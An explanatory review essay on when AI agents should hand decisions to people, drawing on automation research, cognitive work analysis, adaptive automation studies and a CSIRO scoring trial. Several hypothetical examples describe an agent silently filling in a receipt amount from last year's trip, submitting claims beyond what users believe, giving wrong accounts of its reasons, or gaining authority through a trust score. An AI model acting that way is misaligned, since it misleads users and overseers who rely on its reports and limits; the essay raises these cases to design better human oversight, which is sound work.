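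Wickens and colleagues also objected to the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues also thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had given too little weight to the operators' own reports of out-of-the-loop problems, which increased with automation.

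Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They addressed the small sample by adding data from two more scenarios, which gave the analysis a 94% chance of detecting the kind of effect they were looking for. They still found no effect on response times or task performance. They also pointed out that the meta-analysis had used indirect measures of awareness, such as whether people followed wrong advice. They thought the operators' ratings might reflect unfamiliarity with the new system.

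The extra data make a large effect in these scenarios unlikely, but they don't resolve the objection about the valve. The experiment is good evidence that trained crews can use highly automated procedures without getting worse at handling faults in the plant. It doesn't show how they would cope if the procedure system sent them to the wrong step. The task may also have left little judgment to automate, because the people who wrote the procedures had already made many of the choices.

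The meta-analysis covers failures of the automation itself, and nine experiments are enough to make a designer cautious, but not to predict how much worse a particular professional will do. In their 2018 paper *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning had gone further, questioning whether frameworks based on levels of automation help designers at all.

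### What counts as a failure?

The argument about the valve led to a wider one. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers define automation failure too narrowly or too broadly. Under a narrow definition, automation fails only if it stops working. Under a broad one, it fails whenever it surprises the user, which covers almost anything. They proposed a classification of failures, which applies to agents fairly easily:

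| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Possible example with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | The automation loses a function | The agent's connection to the expense system breaks |
| Systemic | The automation works as designed in conditions its designers didn't plan for, or hides a fault elsewhere | The agent can't read a receipt, so it fills in the amount from last year's trip |
| Interaction breakdown | The person can't tell what the automation is doing or is able to do | The user thinks the agent is drafting claims, but a setting lets it submit them |
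| Human or organisational slip | Poor training, heavy workload or unclear policy leads to misuse | Nobody told the manager that the agent could file claims |

Systemic failures are dangerous because work seems to continue normally. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated, so the crew didn't realise how serious the problem was, and the aircraft later fell thousands of feet before they regained control. Bainbridge had warned that automation can hide a fault in this way until the fault is beyond control, and wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. An agent that works around every obstacle may seem helpful, but it can hide faults in the same way.

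In one of fifteen commentaries on the 2024 article, Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and matched 93 failure events to the classification. Only two studies had used a systemic failure. Another commentator pointed out that experimenters usually make automation fail at random, so participants can't learn when to expect a failure. At work, people may learn that their automation fails more often in certain conditions, just as an agent's user may learn to check how it handles foreign currencies.

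van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, proposed sorting failures by Rasmussen's levels of skill, rules and knowledge. They also argued that operators care about whether they have lost the automation's support, whatever its designers count as a failure. Endsley used her commentary to criticise the nuclear experiment again. The commentators didn't agree on a definition, but none of them defended the failures in typical experiments as realistic.

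These distinctions affect what the evidence can show about handoffs. When the expense system rejects a hotel bill and the agent asks what to do, the agent still works and the fault is outside it, as with the stuck valve. The nuclear result is reassuring about such cases. If the agent has misread the receipt and carries on, the failure is systemic, and neither side has much evidence about how well people notice such failures or recover from them.

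### People working with AI

None of these experiments used a language model. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers AI more generally, in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI systems working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while combinations did better at creating content. Combining the two tended to improve performance when people were better at the task than the AI system, and to reduce it when the system was better.

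Those experiments measured the quality of the joint result, not whether the person could take over, but they still weaken the case for handing every choice to a person. As agents improve, they will outperform people on more decisions, and adding a person may then make the result worse. Human approval similarly added little to Anthropic's classifier. But this applies only to decisions that have a correct answer, not to a choice between a cheap hotel and a convenient one.

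Workplaces don't necessarily automate the stages that researchers recommend. Niehaus and colleagues report a large survey of German workers in which much of the automation made decisions and left people to carry them out. A warehouse system that tells a worker which shelf to visit next is an example of this arrangement. Following its instructions may keep the worker familiar with the shelves, but it gives them no practice in planning the route. Bainbridge objected to this arrangement because people who only follow a computer's instructions get no practice at being "intelligent".

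A designer can also automate the analysis by accident. Holmberg and colleagues argue that systems meant to support a decision often do the person's analysis for them, which risks turning the person into a passive supervisor. For example, an agent might summarise a dispute over an expense claim as "the traveller booked late". A manager who reads only this summary still makes the final choice, but bases it on the agent's explanation. For the manager to do the analysis, the agent would have to show the booking date, the hotel prices on that date and the traveller's own account.

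In *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026) argue that generative AI automates all four stages at once. Someone who asks a chatbot how to answer an angry customer can receive an interpretation of the complaint, a recommended response and the finished email, and an agent can also send it. Unless a designer adds a step for it, the user may never get to consider the facts while the choice is still open.

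Pak and colleagues also point out that nearly a billion people use this technology, mostly without training and for any task they like. They contrast this with the research that established effects such as the lumberjack effect, which studied trained operators doing a limited range of work. Most participants in the 2014 meta-analysis were actually students, although they had practised the task beforehand. Pak and colleagues report no experiment in their commentary, and they leave open whether the older effects will persist, grow stronger or change.

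### Agents that run for hours

Some of these findings depend on how quickly things go wrong. Bainbridge thought that a system needs a reliable automatic response if it can fail within seconds, because no operator could respond in time. If the process can be left for several minutes, the operator has time to work out what is happening. If stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. Unlike an aircraft in flight, an agent editing code can usually do this, because the files will stay the same until the programmer returns.

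Much of the damage in the older experiments came from slow responses to a process that kept changing. If an agent can pause safely, a slow takeover causes a delay but not usually an accident. Bainbridge noted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. The older results apply more directly to agents that trade shares or repair a live website. They also apply to tasks that are unsafe to leave half finished, such as moving customer records between databases while customers are placing orders.

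In almost any long task, the person who takes over needs time to understand the state of the work. If a programmer earns $60 an hour and needs 20 minutes to understand what the agent has done, a takeover costs $20 before any useful work begins. That is ten times the cost of the $2 prompt in the branch clean-up. The agent could reduce this cost by keeping a running record of what it has tried, what it has decided and what it plans to do next. The harness should also keep its own log of the agent's actions, since the agent's account of its reasons may be wrong.

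The limits of monitoring also apply to AI agents. A user is even less likely to watch an agent for three hours than an operator is to watch a control panel, because most users start an agent so they can do something else. A designer shouldn't rely on the user to notice that the agent has gone off course.

The problem of lost skill applies partly to AI agents. Filing expenses and reviewing code involve nothing like the fine control of a plant, but they do involve something like diagnosing an unfamiliar fault, and a programmer who leaves all the debugging to an agent may lose that ability. Untrained users are a different problem because they may never have had the skill. Someone who can't program can choose an app's features, but can't take over when the agent can't get it to run. The designer has to send that handoff to someone who can program, who will need even longer to understand the work.

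Whether an agent should hand over before a choice depends on what the handoff is for. If the choice turns on the person's priorities or authority, they should make it while it is still open, even if this leaves them no better prepared to take over. If the organisation also needs that person to finish the task when the agent can't, they need regular practice at doing the work. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them time on a simulator. She also said that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

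## Should handoff points be fixed in advance or move as the work changes?

The clean-up rule fixes the handoff points before the agent starts by requiring it always to ask about unmerged branches and colleagues' branches. Some researchers who extended cognitive work analysis would object to a fixed list like this, because people doing complex work keep changing who does what.

### How teams reorganise themselves

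*Integrated System Design* (Naikar and Elix, 2016) draws on field studies of such changes. Rochlin and colleagues found that navy aircraft carriers had a strict formal chain of command, but crews worked in a flatter arrangement during complex operations. Junior sailors then made critical decisions without approval, especially when time was short. In a large fire department that Bigley and Roberts studied, the first captain to reach a fire takes command and assigns roles as more crews arrive. In operating theatres, an anaesthetist may help one nurse because another is busy.

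Naikar calls this self-organisation. The division of work emerges from how individuals respond to the situation and to each other. It then shapes what they do next until the situation changes again. Sometimes people even break a rule. One firefighter described spraying a fire from opposite sides, which the department's procedures prohibit because one crew can push the fire towards the other. The department accepted such improvisations if they served its goals and were unlikely to hurt anyone.

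A designer who assigns every decision in advance can plan only for situations that somebody anticipated. Naikar and Elix therefore propose recording what each person or machine *can* be responsible for, and letting them work out who *will* be responsible at any moment.

### The diagram of work organisation possibilities

The record takes the form of a diagram of work organisation possibilities. The analyst first models the work using the first three phases of CWA. For each piece of work, the analyst then asks whether any of six criteria limits who can take it on, whatever the situation. Naikar and Elix illustrate the criteria with a future maritime surveillance aircraft for the Australian air force:

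| Criterion | What it means for the crew |
|---|---|
| Compliance with rules | The captain must be one of the flying crew, so only they can take on work that needs the captain's authority, such as arming weapons |
| Safety and reliability | Two people share responsibility for piloting, although one could manage |
| Access to information and controls | Only people at a window can look for targets by eye |
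| Coordination | One person running all the sensors would need the least coordination |
| Competencies | Nobody could learn to run all the sensors in a reasonable time |
| Workload | One person running all the sensors would have too much to do |

These limits still allow many arrangements. The aircraft has four stations with windows. With one person at each, any one or more of them could look for targets, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possibilities. If an electrical failure disabled the sensors, the crew could put extra people at the windows. Naikar and Elix estimated roughly 10²⁷ arrangements for the whole aircraft. A designer doesn't have to plan for each one. If the displays at every station support all the work its occupant can take on, the crew can adopt any arrangement when they need it.

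Limits based on coordination or workload seldom hold in every situation. For example, a crew may accept a heavy workload for ten minutes. Firm limits come mostly from rules, safety, access and competence.

Elix and Naikar, in *Designing for Adaptation in Workers’ Individual Behaviours and Collective Structures*, used the diagram to decide who on a patrol aircraft should operate a small uncrewed aircraft that it launches. People at any of six workstations could do it, but different criteria favoured different people. The operators of the radar and other non-acoustic sensors had the lightest workload but the least experience. The senior tactical commander knew how to employ an aircraft but could be very busy. The air force accepted the resulting design for further development.

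In the branch clean-up, a design based on such a diagram would let a user tell the agent at any time what "old-login" was for, even if the rule has not triggered a question.

### Applying the idea to AI

Naikar and other colleagues extend this argument to AI in *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023). They object to assigning functions in advance, even when the assignments can switch between person and machine, because someone still has to anticipate the conditions for each switch.

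In a hypothetical example, an ambulance control centre has to respond to a broken leg and a heart attack. The AI sends the nearest ambulance with a first-aid crew to the broken leg and the nearest one with a crew trained in resuscitation to the heart attack. A dispatcher notices that the first ambulance is closer to the heart attack and sends both ambulances there, so that the first crew can help until the second arrives. On another call, a driver crosses a golf course to avoid a blocked road, and the AI works out a new route from there. The person and the AI keep changing each other's plans without a formal handover.

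The paper also questions whether people can approve or veto what an AI proposes. Go and chess grandmasters have sometimes been unable to tell in time whether a computer's move was brilliant or a mistake. The paper favours letting people shape the options, and cites a study of military transport scheduling by Roth and others. In that study, the machine's options were usually out of date, partly because the commander's priorities had changed. When people could adjust how the machine generated options and add their own, they considered a wider range than they might have alone.

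The 2023 paper acknowledges that nobody has yet demonstrated the use of CWA to design self-organising teams of people and AI. Today's agents also face a practical obstacle, because something has to prompt a handoff to move. In the ambulance example, a dispatcher learns about the blocked road by overhearing a colleague. People in one room notice when someone needs help, but a user who leaves an agent running overnight doesn't notice anything until morning.

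### Trust scores

Handoff points might move when team members come to trust each other more or less. Baber and colleagues explored this with the four simulated agents in their maze. They divide trust into three parts. Capability is whether an agent can perform a function now, which depends on its abilities, where it is and whether it is busy. Predictability is how likely the agent is to succeed. Integrity is whether it keeps to the team's values and rules, and how it balances its own goals against the team's.

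The agents have different roles. Red squares are tokens for one agent to collect but traps for others, so an agent that stops to collect tokens may delay the team's escape. Each agent's trust in the others rises and falls with what it sees them do. If the agent best suited to a function has lost its teammates' trust, the function can go to the next most suitable one, provided that agent also works within the moral and legal limits.

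Similarly, an expenses agent might handle larger claims after processing several correctly, then hand more of them to a person after misreading a receipt. Baber and colleagues report that trust rises and falls in the simulation, which had no human participants, but they give no figures on whether this improves the team's results.

Trust scores have a weakness that the maze doesn't test. If a designer averages the three parts of the score, strength in one can hide weakness in another. An agent scoring 0.9 for capability, 0.9 for predictability and 0.3 for integrity has the same average as one scoring 0.7 on all three, but a company should be far more worried about the first. An agent should have to meet a minimum integrity score before its other scores count.

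The score also depends on reviewers noticing mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 10 claims in 100 wrong, and reviewers catch 13.6% of the wrong ones, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands. They would notice one or two, so the agent would appear about 99% reliable and would earn more freedom. To avoid this, the company would have to check a random sample of claims thoroughly.

### Is there time to take over?

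A handoff also fails if the person can't respond in time. Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators and autonomous, automated, and manual control systems*, offer a way to check this, which they call the Joint Control Framework. It combines the abstraction hierarchy with two other models of how people control and understand a process, and adds time. The analyst decides which people, machines and processes to include, then places their activity on six levels:

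| Level | What it covers | The hotel bill |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | What kind of situation this is | A routine claim or an exception |
| Effects | The overall goals | Repaying the traveller |
| Values | Trade-offs and thresholds | The traveller's $40 against the project's budget |
| Generic | Reusable plans | Ask for an exception |
| Implementations | The plan fitted to this case | Ask this manager before Friday |
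| Physical | Objects and actions on them | The receipt and the claim form |

The analyst draws the levels as horizontal lines, like a musical stave, and marks each moment when a person or machine perceives something, makes a decision or acts. The "score" shows how long each part of the work takes, how often a person has to switch between goals and details, and where two jobs need attention at the same time.

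*Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic* (Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius, 2021) presents such a score for a simulated city in which two parcel services have crossing routes. The operator adds both services to the simulator and sees predicted conflicts after about 1 minute 8 seconds. At 1:47, the operator puts a zone around each delivery hub that only that hub's drones may enter. Conflicts remain between the hubs, so at 2:40 the operator moves one service to a different altitude. The operator then checks for new conflicts and is satisfied at 3:23.

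If the drones were already in the air and a minute from a conflict, the operator couldn't finish this work in time. An operator would probably need longer than the researchers' three and a half minutes, because the researchers had played the scenario several times. Lundberg and colleagues had originally imagined the operator doing the work during the flights, but moved it to the planning stage, before take-off. Air traffic controllers in one of their workshops concluded that when an operator has no time to act, the designer must automate the task or delegate it.

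The same check works for agents. If a programmer needs 20 minutes to understand what an agent has done to a live website, and customers start losing orders after five minutes, the programmer can't be the only fallback. The agent could restore the last working version itself and then ask what to do next.

### When to ask

In *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg use the framework to decide when to ask an individual question. In their scenario, an automated system manages air traffic while a human controller sets the goals. Two aircraft are going to pass too close to each other. The most efficient solution is to turn one slightly right, but this would take it 1.7 nautical miles closer to the neighbouring sector than the rules allow. Turning it left breaks no rule but makes the flight longer. Only the controller can ask the neighbouring sector for permission.

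The system calculates three moments. The first is the deadline by which it must have the controller's answer for the turn to work. Subtracting a fixed minimum response time from that deadline gives the second, the last moment to ask. The third is the earliest moment to ask, which is needed because a conflict predicted too far ahead may never happen. The controller can adjust this one. Suppose the aircraft has to turn in ten minutes, the controller needs at least two minutes to respond, and the earliest moment is eight minutes before the turn. The system can then ask at any time between two and eight minutes from now. It monitors the controller's workload, for example by eye tracking, and asks at a quiet moment. If there isn't one, it turns the aircraft left without asking.

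In Nylin and colleagues' design, the timing of the system's questions changes with the situation, but the kind of question stays the same so that controllers know what to expect. The controller decides whether the aircraft may fly closer to the border than usual to save distance, not whether it should turn left or right, because answering that would require studying the traffic. The scenario was scripted and no controllers tried the system, so we don't know whether they would find the questions well timed.

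The default is safe because turning left is within the rules. If nobody answers, the flight is a little longer, but the system hasn't exceeded its authority. Keeping the branches is an equally safe default in the clean-up, and because that agent can wait, it has less reason to interrupt someone at a bad moment.

### Do agents know when to ask?

Other designs calculate during the work whether a question is worth asking. Some products already do this with a confidence threshold, which applies to one action at a time. The formula from Daull and colleagues instead picks the set of questions that gives the greatest total benefit in the time the person has.

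Suppose an expert has ten minutes to answer an agent's questions. One question would take eight minutes and has an estimated benefit of 10. Two others would take five minutes each, with estimated benefits of 7 and 6. The agent should ask the two shorter questions, for a total benefit of 13, even though the long one has the largest benefit on its own. In practice, an agent meets its questions one by one, so it has to guess whether a better use of the expert's time will come up later.

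In 2025, Daull and colleagues tested their system with ten participants from a team of young data scientists, who guided it in one-hour sessions. They compared human guidance throughout, full automation, and human guidance followed by automation. The third scored highest, which suggests that human guidance helps most early on, while the agents are still learning what the task requires. But the formula didn't set the handoff triggers, so this result doesn't show that it finds the right moments to hand off.

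An agent's own requests may also be too few or badly chosen. *Human-Robot Interaction via a Joint-Initiative Supervised Autonomy (JISA) Framework* (2022) tested an arrangement in which either the person or the machine can start an intervention. On a puzzle-reconstruction task, this arrangement reached 97.2% accuracy, better than both full autonomy and having the person help only when the machine asked. On a mapping task, it halved the time required. The likely explanation is that a person watching may notice a problem when the machine is confidently wrong and so doesn't ask for help. This applies to AI agents too, although the systems tested weren't language models.

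Even an agent that recognises its uncertainty may have a reason not to ask. In the maze that Baber and colleagues designed, an agent can either move or send a message on each turn, so it gives up a move when it asks for help. A developer who rewards an agent only for finishing tasks quickly could also discourage it from asking. The experiments by Vijayvargiya and others show that an agent's questions can improve its work, but they don't show that it will ask whenever it should.

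### Experiments on sharing the work

Adaptive automation changes a machine's share of the work during a task. For example, it may take over some of an operator's tasks when the workload rises and return them when it falls. A designer who wants to switch between levels of automation first needs to know how people perform at each level.

Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, compared four levels in a simulated military search. Each of 41 participants supervised four drones on four five-minute missions, one at each level. The drones photographed possible targets, and the team had to classify each as friendly, enemy or neutral. The participant then chose a safe route for a convoy. The drones were about 92% reliable at both finding and classifying targets, and participants knew the drones made mistakes.

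| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the drones help classify a target | They don't | Suggest a type | Preselect a type for the person to confirm | Record a type, which the person can change later |
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Participants who chose an unsafe route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

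Consent and veto produced better identification, lower workload and less stress than manual and advice. Consent and veto did not differ significantly on any of these measures. But participants left more of the drones' wrong classifications uncorrected under veto than under consent or advice. Rebensky and colleagues suggest that the participants had become complacent, and recommend consent for this kind of task.

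The gains were modest, with a difference of about one target in a 24-target mission between manual and consent. The numbers of unsafe routes are too small to rank the levels. Advice did little, even though the drones gave the same information as under consent. One participant said having to categorise each target was still time-consuming. Preselecting the answer may have saved people enough effort to look elsewhere for mistakes.

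Preselection could have a different effect on an agent's approval prompts. About one in twelve of the drones' classifications was wrong, so participants were often reminded to check, and each mission lasted only five minutes. A developer may go through hundreds of safe prompts before a dangerous one appears, and a preselected "approve" would make it even easier to miss.

The level stayed the same throughout each mission, so the experiment compares the levels but can't show whether switching between them would help. Rebensky and colleagues suggest that the level could change with workload or the task's risk.

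### The case for fixed points

Fixed handoffs are easier to audit than ones that move as the work changes. If an agent must always ask before deleting an unmerged branch, an auditor can list every such deletion and look for the owner's answer. If the agent asks only when its confidence is low or the owner isn't busy, the auditor also has to reconstruct the agent's confidence estimate and the owner's workload at the time, then judge whether the agent should have asked.

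People can also train for handoffs they expect. A new programmer can quickly learn that the agent always asks about unmerged work. If the agent later stops asking because its trust score rose, the programmer may assume that somebody is still checking. Moving the handoff can therefore leave people unaware of what the automation is doing.

The most important advantage of a fixed point is that the harness can enforce it whatever the agent believes about its own abilities. An agent that misunderstands a task may also misjudge whether it needs help, so the same error can cause it both to act wrongly and to fail to ask.

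Even flexible designs eventually need some fixed rules. Nylin and colleagues report an argument by Kaber, who helped develop the ten-level scheme of automation, that the engineers who receive a design need to know who does what in each situation. They also describe a suggestion by Gutzwiller and others that a team write a "working agreement" on how it will divide tasks under different conditions and when that division will change. Handoff points can then move, but only in ways the team has agreed on. The release freeze in the branch clean-up works like this, since everyone knows in advance that it stops all deletions.

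The main weakness of fixed handoff points is that they cover only what somebody foresaw. The clean-up rule didn't cover the live website that depended on a merged branch because nobody had foreseen that case.

### Fixed authority, flexible competence

Handoff points that protect someone's authority should stay fixed, but those that depend on competence can move, because competence varies with the task, the evidence and the people available.

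Effective teams already do something like this. In the fire department, formal authority did not move, but senior officers often deferred to whoever knew most about the problem. In the diagram of work organisation possibilities, rules likewise set firm limits, and tasks move within them as workload changes. Daull and colleagues also allow for permanent human checks where people cannot delegate a decision to an agent because they are responsible for it.

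For the clean-up, the division could look like this:

| Decision | What stays fixed | What can move |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a colleague's branch | The owner has to agree | When the agent asks |
| Discard the user's unmerged work | The user chooses | How much evidence the agent attaches |
| Summarise what a branch contains | The original commits stay available | How many summaries the user checks, depending on past errors |
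| Delete the user's merged branches | No deletions during a release freeze | Whether the agent asks first, such as when it finds a website that uses the branch |

A flexible trigger can always add a question, as in the last row, but it should never remove one that protects someone's authority, however sure the agent is of the answer. Misjudged consent caused most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined.

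Emergencies are the hardest case for fixed authority. Suppose the agent finds a customer password in a colleague's branch while the colleague is on a long flight. In an emergency on an aircraft carrier, a junior sailor might act first and explain later. An agent can't answer for its decision as the sailor can, so the team should settle beforehand what it may do. The team could let the agent block access to the branch, which is easy to reverse, and require it to contact the team leader before deleting anything.

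The company can still revise the fixed limits. If the agent handles expense claims well, a manager might let it approve larger exceptions, and the company can record who changed the limit and why. If a trust score raised the limit automatically, the agent would gain authority that nobody had decided to give it.

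## How well has cognitive work analysis itself been tested?

A fixed handoff point can send a decision to a person only if someone has identified that decision in advance. The case for using cognitive work analysis to identify these decisions rests on three separate claims: that different analysts would build similar models, that designs based on the models work better than others, and that using the models leads to better handoff points. Most of the experiments have tested designs, particularly displays for industrial plants.

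### Do analysts agree?

If two analysts modelled the same company and recorded different values, they would find different conflicts, and their agents would stop in different places. *Validating Methods in Cognitive Engineering* compares two abstraction hierarchies of naval combat vessels that researchers had built separately over roughly the same period. The models had similar scope and content. Some differences arose because one model covered more of the ship or went into more detail. Others came from choices about method, such as how to treat sensors and represent some of the more abstract constraints.

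Differences in method could easily change when an agent hands a decision to a person. An analyst who leaves sensors out of the model may not notice that a manager is relying on the same scanned receipt as the agent. If one analyst records "equal treatment" as a value and another treats it as a detail of how staff check claims, only the first will find a conflict when an exception for one traveller is unfair to another.

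The comparison is mildly encouraging. But the ships were similar but not identical, so it is hard to separate disagreements between analysts from differences between the ships. The researchers were also comparing their own models, so we can't tell from the comparison how well beginners would do.

In *Validating the Strategies Analysis Diagram*, Cornelissen, McClure and colleagues (2014) tested novices on the diagram, a newer tool for CWA's third phase that maps the different ways someone could carry out an activity. They measured validity, meaning how closely a novice's diagram matched a reference standard, and test-retest reliability, meaning how closely a novice's second attempt matched the first. Individual novices' results were only average, but both measures improved when the researchers pooled the individual diagrams into a group model. Cornelissen (2017), in *How can they do it?*,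 a thesis that covers the diagram's development, calls the novices' performance "satisfactory but not optimal".

Test-retest reliability is a weaker property than agreement between analysts, because one analyst can leave out the same thing twice. Combining several analysts' models deals with omissions more directly. Suppose each analyst has a 60% chance of noticing that a live website depends on an old branch. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices is 84% with two analysts (1 − 0.4²) and about 94% with three. The real gain would be smaller, since analysts who read the same documents and interview the same people tend to miss the same things. Combining models also brings together everyone's mistakes, so someone has to check the combined model for them. Cornelissen and colleagues recommend that analysts first work alone, and that another analyst or the whole group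 then combine their models.

These two studies cover work domains and strategies. They don't show whether analysts would agree on a decision ladder, and therefore on the step at which an agent should stop.

### Displays built on the abstraction hierarchy

Ecological interface design uses CWA to design displays. As Naikar explains, the designer uses the abstraction hierarchy to choose what information to show, and Rasmussen's levels of skill, rules and knowledge to choose how to show it. The display should let operators act directly on objects on the screen, give each constraint its own visible form, and preserve the links between purposes and equipment.

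A conventional display for a water tank might show that 10 litres a minute flow in and 8 flow out. An ecological display would also show the balance between them, which implies that the tank should gain 2 litres a minute. If the level stays flat, the operator can see that water is escaping somewhere, even if no designer anticipated that leak.

In the controlled experiments Naikar summarises, ecological displays generally improved performance on complex or non-routine tasks and did no harm on simple or routine ones. The advantage remained when researchers presented both the ecological and the conventional information as plain text and numbers, so it didn't come only from better graphics. Performance also rose as designers added information from higher levels of the hierarchy, and when they grouped information by the links between means and ends.

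The result about higher levels is the most relevant to handoffs, because those levels describe the purposes and values that a person has to weigh. However, Naikar selected representative studies rather than reviewing every one. Outside process control, in fields such as medicine and aviation, there were only one or two experiments for each kind of system.

One of the most realistic tests took place in a full-scope simulator of a 1,200-megawatt nuclear plant. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, recruited six licensed crews, each with a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side, so the results concern only the six turbine operators. Each crew used three kinds of display: a computerised version of the plant's old wall panels, an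 improved version with extra graphics and trend charts, and the ecological displays.

The crews faced six problems, three of which the plant's procedures covered. Each problem began with 5 to 10 minutes in which an attentive operator could notice something wrong before the first alarm. The crew then had about half an hour to deal with it. Experts had listed the best actions in advance, and an observer awarded up to three points for each.

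The ecological displays had a marked advantage only in detecting an unanticipated problem before the alarm. Lau and colleagues had expected the displays to help most with unanticipated problems, but after the alarm the displays made little difference even to those. The interaction between display, kind of problem and phase accounted for 12% of the variation in scores after adjusting for workload (omega squared = 0.12, *p* = 0.02). Averaged over all situations, the type of display had no significant effect. Because the study had six operators, the true size of the benefit could be quite different.

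Kwok (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant*, tested ecological displays with six crews from Sweden's Forsmark 3 plant. The operators' situation awareness was comparable to that with traditional displays, even though the ecological ones were unfamiliar. The crews had only about seven hours of training, so they may not have got the most from the new displays. Kwok predicted that situation awareness would improve with training and experience.

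The abstraction hierarchy may also not be enough by itself. *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control* (Jamieson, 2007) tested professional operators as they monitored, diagnosed and responded to faults in a simulated petrochemical plant. Some used the plant's current displays, others an ecological display based only on the work domain, and others an ecological display that added information from an analysis of their tasks. Operators were faster and took fewer control actions with either ecological display than with the current ones, but only the display with task information also improved their diagnoses and performance scores. If this carries over to agents, a manager deciding on a hotel exception needs to know the claim's status as well as which values are at stake.

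### Why better displays are only indirect evidence

The operators in these experiments were at the controls from the start, so nobody had to choose when to call them. The clearest benefit in the nuclear study was noticing trouble before an alarm, and an agent's user is unlikely to get that benefit because they usually aren't watching.

The display experiments are more relevant to what people should be told once the agent has stopped. They give some reason to show a manager the remaining budget and the effect on the traveller as well as the proposed claim. But the results may not apply to a manager who opens a request between meetings, without the training a licensed operator has had on a display.

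Industrial plants also suit such displays better than offices do, because their constraints are mostly physical laws, not policies that people can reinterpret.

Naikar reports that CWA's other applications, such as designing teams and evaluating proposed systems, took place mostly in industry and lack empirical evaluation. Deciding when an AI agent should hand a decision to a person is more like designing a team than designing a display. The studies of financial trading and highway maintenance don't provide the missing evaluation, since they demonstrated models without testing them on users.

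### CSIRO's trial on nine scientific tasks

At CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, Irons and colleagues tried a more direct way to decide how people and AI should share a task. They chose between automation, augmentation (a person decides with the system's support) and collaboration (the person and the system take turns building on each other's work).

Their evidence came from cognitive task analysis, which records how experts do their work and what they find difficult. Unlike CWA, it starts from the way people work now. The researchers drew on interviews with 4 experts in growing protein crystals, 12 in annotating genomes and 8 in digitising biological collections. They divided each kind of work into three tasks and scored every task on 18 criteria:

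| What the criteria concern | Criteria |
|---|---|
| The task | Whether it involves a decision, how many steps and facts it has, how much conditions change, how far its parts depend on each other, how much cases vary, missing information, unclear causes and effects, knowledge that is hard to write down |
| The worker | Need to stay aware, need to keep skills, excessive workload, high stakes, social or ethical reasons for a person to decide, enjoyment |
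| The reason for using AI | Greater scale, efficiency, maintaining accuracy, innovation |

An answer earned 0 points if it favoured automation, 2 if it favoured keeping a person involved and 4 if it favoured collaboration. The researchers multiplied each answer's points by a weight and added up the results. High stakes had a weight of 3 and so added 6 points, while reliance on knowledge that is hard to write down added 2.

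| Task | Total | Recommended mode |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph specimens | 16 | Automation |
| Judge whether crystals have formed | 24 | Augmentation |
| Transcribe specimen labels | 25 | Augmentation |
| Check the transcribed labels | 29 | Augmentation |
| Choose the first conditions for growing crystals | 30 | Augmentation |
| Check the genome data | 30 | Augmentation |
| Choose follow-up conditions for better crystals | 35 | Collaboration |
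| Identify genes in a sequence | 35 | Collaboration |
| Identify what the genes do | 35 | Collaboration |

The recommendations look sensible. Photographing specimens is routine, whereas a scientist choosing follow-up conditions often doesn't know why the last set failed. But Irons and colleagues identified the three clusters after calculating the totals, and they didn't build the recommended systems and test them. The trial shows that people can apply the criteria, but it doesn't show whether the resulting division of work is good.

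Applying them took a fair amount of judgment. Two researchers scored each task and gave opposite answers, such as "yes" and "no" or "low" and "high", about 20% of the time. Another 15% of the time, one chose "medium" and the other "low" or "high". They settled the opposite answers by discussion and averaged the milder disagreements. The group had already scored one task together and adjusted the wording, so newcomers might disagree more.

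Adding up the points causes a more basic problem. The researchers classed photographing specimens as high-stakes, yet it received the lowest total because nearly every other criterion favoured automation. If they had also classed checking genome data as high-stakes, its total would have risen from 30 to 36, above all three candidates for collaboration. High stakes are a reason to involve a person, but they aren't obviously a reason for that person to have a long exchange with an AI system instead of receiving a recommendation from it. Irons and colleagues acknowledge that the modes don't really lie on a single scale and that the criteria can interact.

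They also acknowledge that one criterion may override the rest. If there is a social or ethical reason for a person to decide, full automation may never be an option, whatever the total. A fixed limit on authority works the same way. But all nine tasks scored "no" on that criterion, so the trial included no case like the hotel exception.

Cognitive task analysis interviews concentrate on difficult decisions, so an analyst can miss tedious work that would be easy to automate. The researchers also didn't specifically ask about risks or ethics, although they felt they had learned enough to score both.

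Even with better scoring, the method would recommend a mode for a whole task. It would not determine whether an agent transcribing specimen labels should stop when a collector's handwritten digit could be a 1 or a 7. Irons and colleagues suggest that the criteria may be most useful as a guide to what developers should find out, and as a reason to pause before automating everything.

### What would a direct test look like?

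Researchers could test the claim about handoff points by running the same agent on the same tasks with two sets of checkpoints. One set would come from a cognitive work analysis and the other from a simple rule, such as having the agent ask before any action that is irreversible or affects something another person owns. People who took no part in the analysis would decide beforehand which decisions should go to a person, and to whom, so that the analysts wouldn't be judging their own work.

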